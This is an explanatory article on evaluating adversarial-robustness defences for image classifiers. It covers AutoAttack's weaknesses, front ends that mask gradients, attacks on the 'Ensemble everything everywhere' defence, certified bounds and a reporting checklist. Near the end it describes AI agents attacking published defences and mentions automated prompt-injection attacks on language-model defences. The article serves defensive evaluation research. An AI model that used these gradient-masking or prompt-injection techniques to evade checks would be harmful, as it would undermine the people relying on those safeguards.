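Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Nobody had yet broken two of the defences whose evaluations failed. For one of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode, so the model kept changing during the attack. With the layers frozen and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15%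 to 1% or less. The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack ignored. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its own prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its two-class network labels every clean image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

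An attack that fails the test can still work against the defence. Four improved attacks scored below 95% but greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. An attack that passes may also be too weak, because the planted examples differ from $x_c$ by random noise and may be easier to find than an image that the original classifier mistakes for another object. The test also replaces the last layer, so it misses any masking there unless the evaluator rebuilds that part of the defence.

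### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, automates several of these checks. Its standard version runs four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label), and the black-box Square attack. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. The user has no settings to tune, which makes results comparable and prevents defenders from choosing a weak step size.

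AutoAttack can't attack a non-differentiable component directly, except with Square, and it doesn't account for detectors or other special parts of a defence. Its losses can also fail. The scores from deep neural rejection are often almost equal, which makes the denominator of DLR extremely small, and APGD left 20% accuracy with DLR but 2% with cross-entropy. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, so an evaluator who transfers its output to another model may unknowingly test clean images.

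Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, report that the standard version of AutoAttack only prints an easily missed warning when it detects randomness in a defence. The warning suggests a different version that averages gradients over 20 draws, but that version contains only APGD, so it lacks the black-box attack that might reveal gradient masking.

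### A front end that fools AutoAttack

Boytsov and colleagues built models that exploit both weaknesses. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, on PGD examples, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which usually helps gradients pass through. It made the gradient nearly useless while barely changing the image.

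They don't explain how this happens. One plausible reason is that the training rewards the front end whenever PGD fails. The front end can't make the frozen classifier much more robust, but it can learn to mislead PGD.

To block Square as well, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for each query. Square keeps a change only if the loss improves, but in a random ensemble the loss may improve just because a different model was picked.

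The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. For the ensembles, "AutoAttack" means APGD with averaging followed by Square. The last column gives the result of an attack that bypasses the front end.

| Model with front end | No attack | AutoAttack | Front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ResNet-18s | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Three vision transformers | 96% | 74% | 1% |
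| One adversarially trained model | 95.2% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Three adversarially trained models | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

At the time, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 71.1%, so an ensemble with almost no robustness appeared to match the state of the art. The adversarially trained ensemble appeared to surpass it by almost 20 points. It still scored 18.2% under the bypass attack, so adversarial training had given it some real robustness, but far less than its AutoAttack score indicated.

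Boytsov and colleagues used a very simple bypass attack on the ordinary classifiers. They call it a form of BPDA, but they computed the gradient at the original image instead of at the front end's output, which amounts to attacking the bare classifier and testing the result on the full model. It worked because the front end is so close to the identity function. For the adversarially trained models, they did the same with APGD.

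AutoAttack can work on a random ensemble if the gradients are good. Boytsov and colleagues combined three different kinds of adversarially trained classifiers, without front ends. Accuracy was 64% to 67% under ordinary PGD but 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, which was slightly below the average for the individual classifiers under PGD. So AutoAttack failed on the other ensembles because they combined randomness with gradient masking.

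### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows why a defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack even when the evidence for its robustness is encouraging. Its classifier receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Separate small classifiers make predictions from many of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

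Several results suggested that the defence was truly robust. It was over 90% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its developers reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Starting from a plain grey image, gradient steps towards a chosen label produced recognisable features of that object. Researchers had seen such interpretable gradients in robust models before, and the gradients also suggested that an attacker could optimise through the whole defence.

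In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image. The plot had sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random values. They then tested the original attack with planted adversarial examples, and it found only 60% of them.

The other problem, besides the randomness, was CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across layers, and outputs the $k$-th highest result for each label. Suppose three layers give the labels "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 3). The first subtraction gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−3, 0), and the second changes nothing because the highest value for each label is already 0. With $k=2$, the outputs are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". The −2 comes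 from the middle layer, and small changes to the other two layers have no effect. The gradient is therefore zero for both, even though an attacker would want to push the first layer towards "dog" as well.

Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They added their other improvements one at a time. All figures are accuracies at 8/255:

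| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD through the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with up to 100 draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a separate APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. None of the techniques was new. The results come from 100 images, so sampling error alone is about seven points either way at 14% accuracy, but this doesn't affect the conclusion that AutoAttack greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

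A bug made the first version of this attack appear to reduce accuracy to almost zero. The attack ran PGD up to 20 times and measured each run's perturbation from the previous run's output instead of the original image. Each run stayed within 8/255, but the total could reach 160/255. Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program that uses the original images and the unmodified defence.

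Fort (2025) argues in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the defence still has meaningful robustness. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network. This result is compatible with that of the corrected attack, which tested models trained with the public code, but it is only an upper bound from one set of attacks.

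Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same wrong labels as the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label may no longer be correct. But two selected images are too few to show how often this happens at 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

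### Whether a slow attack counts as protection

Some defenders count it as evidence of security when an attack needs a lot of computation, as Xie and colleagues did for random resizing and Qiu and colleagues did for their randomised preprocessors. Athalye and colleagues reply that making an attack slower does not make the model more robust.

They are right about worst-case robustness, which depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. They are also right in practice about an attacker with a copy of the model, who can run the attack privately for as long as necessary. Cryptographers do rely on attacks requiring too much computation, but they choose keys so long that no realistic computer could complete the best known attack. Slow attacks on image defences usually take only hours, and later attacks are often much faster, as Gao and colleagues showed for random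 resizing.

Slow attacks can hinder the evaluator more than the attacker. With 128 draws, an attack on a diffusion purifier takes about an hour and a half per image. That is manageable for an attacker who needs one image but a serious obstacle for an evaluator who needs hundreds. A defender who makes attacks slower may therefore make the published robust accuracy less reliable without stopping attackers.

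Defenders have a better case when the attacker can only query the model, because the operator can charge for queries, limit them or notice thousands of similar images. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the attack needed over 200 times as many queries when the model's probabilities were hidden, which is a real obstacle if the operator enforces a limit. The defender then has to state the limit and test transferred examples, which the attacker can prepare without querying the model.

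Whether secret randomness counts as protection also depends on the threat model. If the defence draws new values for every prediction, even a white-box attacker doesn't know them in advance, so the defender can count any protection they provide. But the attacker knows how the defence generates the values, can average over many draws, and may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If the defender draws the values once and keeps them secret, they are effectively a password. The robustness claim then holds only while they stay secret, and the evaluator should measure what happens if they leak. A white-box claim can't rely on hiding the defence's design, because the attacker already knows it.

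### Adversarial training and certified bounds

Adversarial training held up better than the other approaches in the 2018 tests. Athalye and colleagues could not find an attack that contradicted the robustness claims for Mądry and colleagues' network. Adversarial training changes the classifier's parameters until PGD examples become harder to find, so it doesn't need to hide the gradient. When gradients are useful, PGD should lower accuracy more than an attack that estimates gradients from outputs. Boytsov and colleagues saw this pattern with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which had 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under the other attack.

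Adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses, as thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all showed, so adversarially trained models need the same checks as any others.

Certified defences provide a lower bound without running an attack. One of them is randomised smoothing, the majority vote over copies of the image with Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability at least $p > 1/2$ on a noisy copy, no perturbation with $\ell_2$ length below

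$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. The defender has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, but a better attack cannot invalidate it.

The certified radius is often smaller than the perturbations that evaluators care about. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, almost three times the radius of 0.64 in this example. Certification doesn't establish whether the prediction is safe beyond that radius, but an attack can show that it is unsafe at some larger distance.

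### Thirteen defences tested adaptively

Weak evaluations continued after the lessons of 2018. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from major machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although the defences' proposers had generally tried adaptive attacks.

Many of the original attacks were called adaptive but didn't target the part of the defence that mattered, or they optimised a loss that could improve without bringing the input closer to misclassification. The successful attacks were often simpler. Attacking k-winners-take-all required smoothing, while attacking the ensemble trained for diversity mainly required more steps. No single attack would have been enough for all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators can't fully automate adaptive attacks. Their results show that calling an attack adaptive is little evidence of its strength.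 They don't show that every defence fails, since Tramèr and colleagues chose which defences to study.

### Can AI agents break defences?

AI agents now offer a way to automate some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could attack 51 implementations of published image defences, and another 24 that experts had rewritten as clear homework exercises. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value.

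The agent had to run the defended model, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then build an iterative one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published implementations. It failed most often at the first stage, often because it couldn't convert complicated image-processing code. Later, it sometimes wrote code that ran without error but gave a useless gradient. In one case, it wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow.

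The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These results are for 2025 models, and current agents may do better. The gap between the published implementations and the exercises suggests that much of the difficulty lay in messy research code, and that a hard-to-follow implementation may look more secure than a clear one.

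Evaluators often test language model defences with fixed collections of malicious prompts or with generic attacks that use little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider neither sufficient. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to adapt prompt injections to ten defences. Some of the defences still worked, especially those that protect the system around the model.

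### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues based their 2019 checklist on errors they had seen in published evaluations. Together with the later tests and failures, it suggests that a report should include:

- The threat model: the norm and budget, what the attacker knows, any limit on queries or computation, and whether the attacker can resubmit an input.
- Clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the same scoring rule, with the number of test inputs and the uncertainty from sampling them.
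- The loss, step size, and numbers of steps, draws and restarts for each attack, with plots showing where further increases stop helping.
- Every component that the attack replaced or skipped, the substitute for each, and results with at least one alternative.
- Results from a black-box attack, from examples transferred from the undefended model, and from the same main attack on the undefended model.
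- Robust accuracy over a range of budgets, including one large enough that accuracy should fall to zero or to chance.
- The attack-failure indicators and the planted-example score, with the score for random guessing beside it.
- The worst result for each input over all attacks, using new random draws for the final score if the defence is randomised.
- The code, trained model and saved adversarial inputs, with a separate program that checks the perturbation budget against the original inputs and scores them on the unmodified defence.
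- The computing time, and the attacks that failed as well as the one that worked best.
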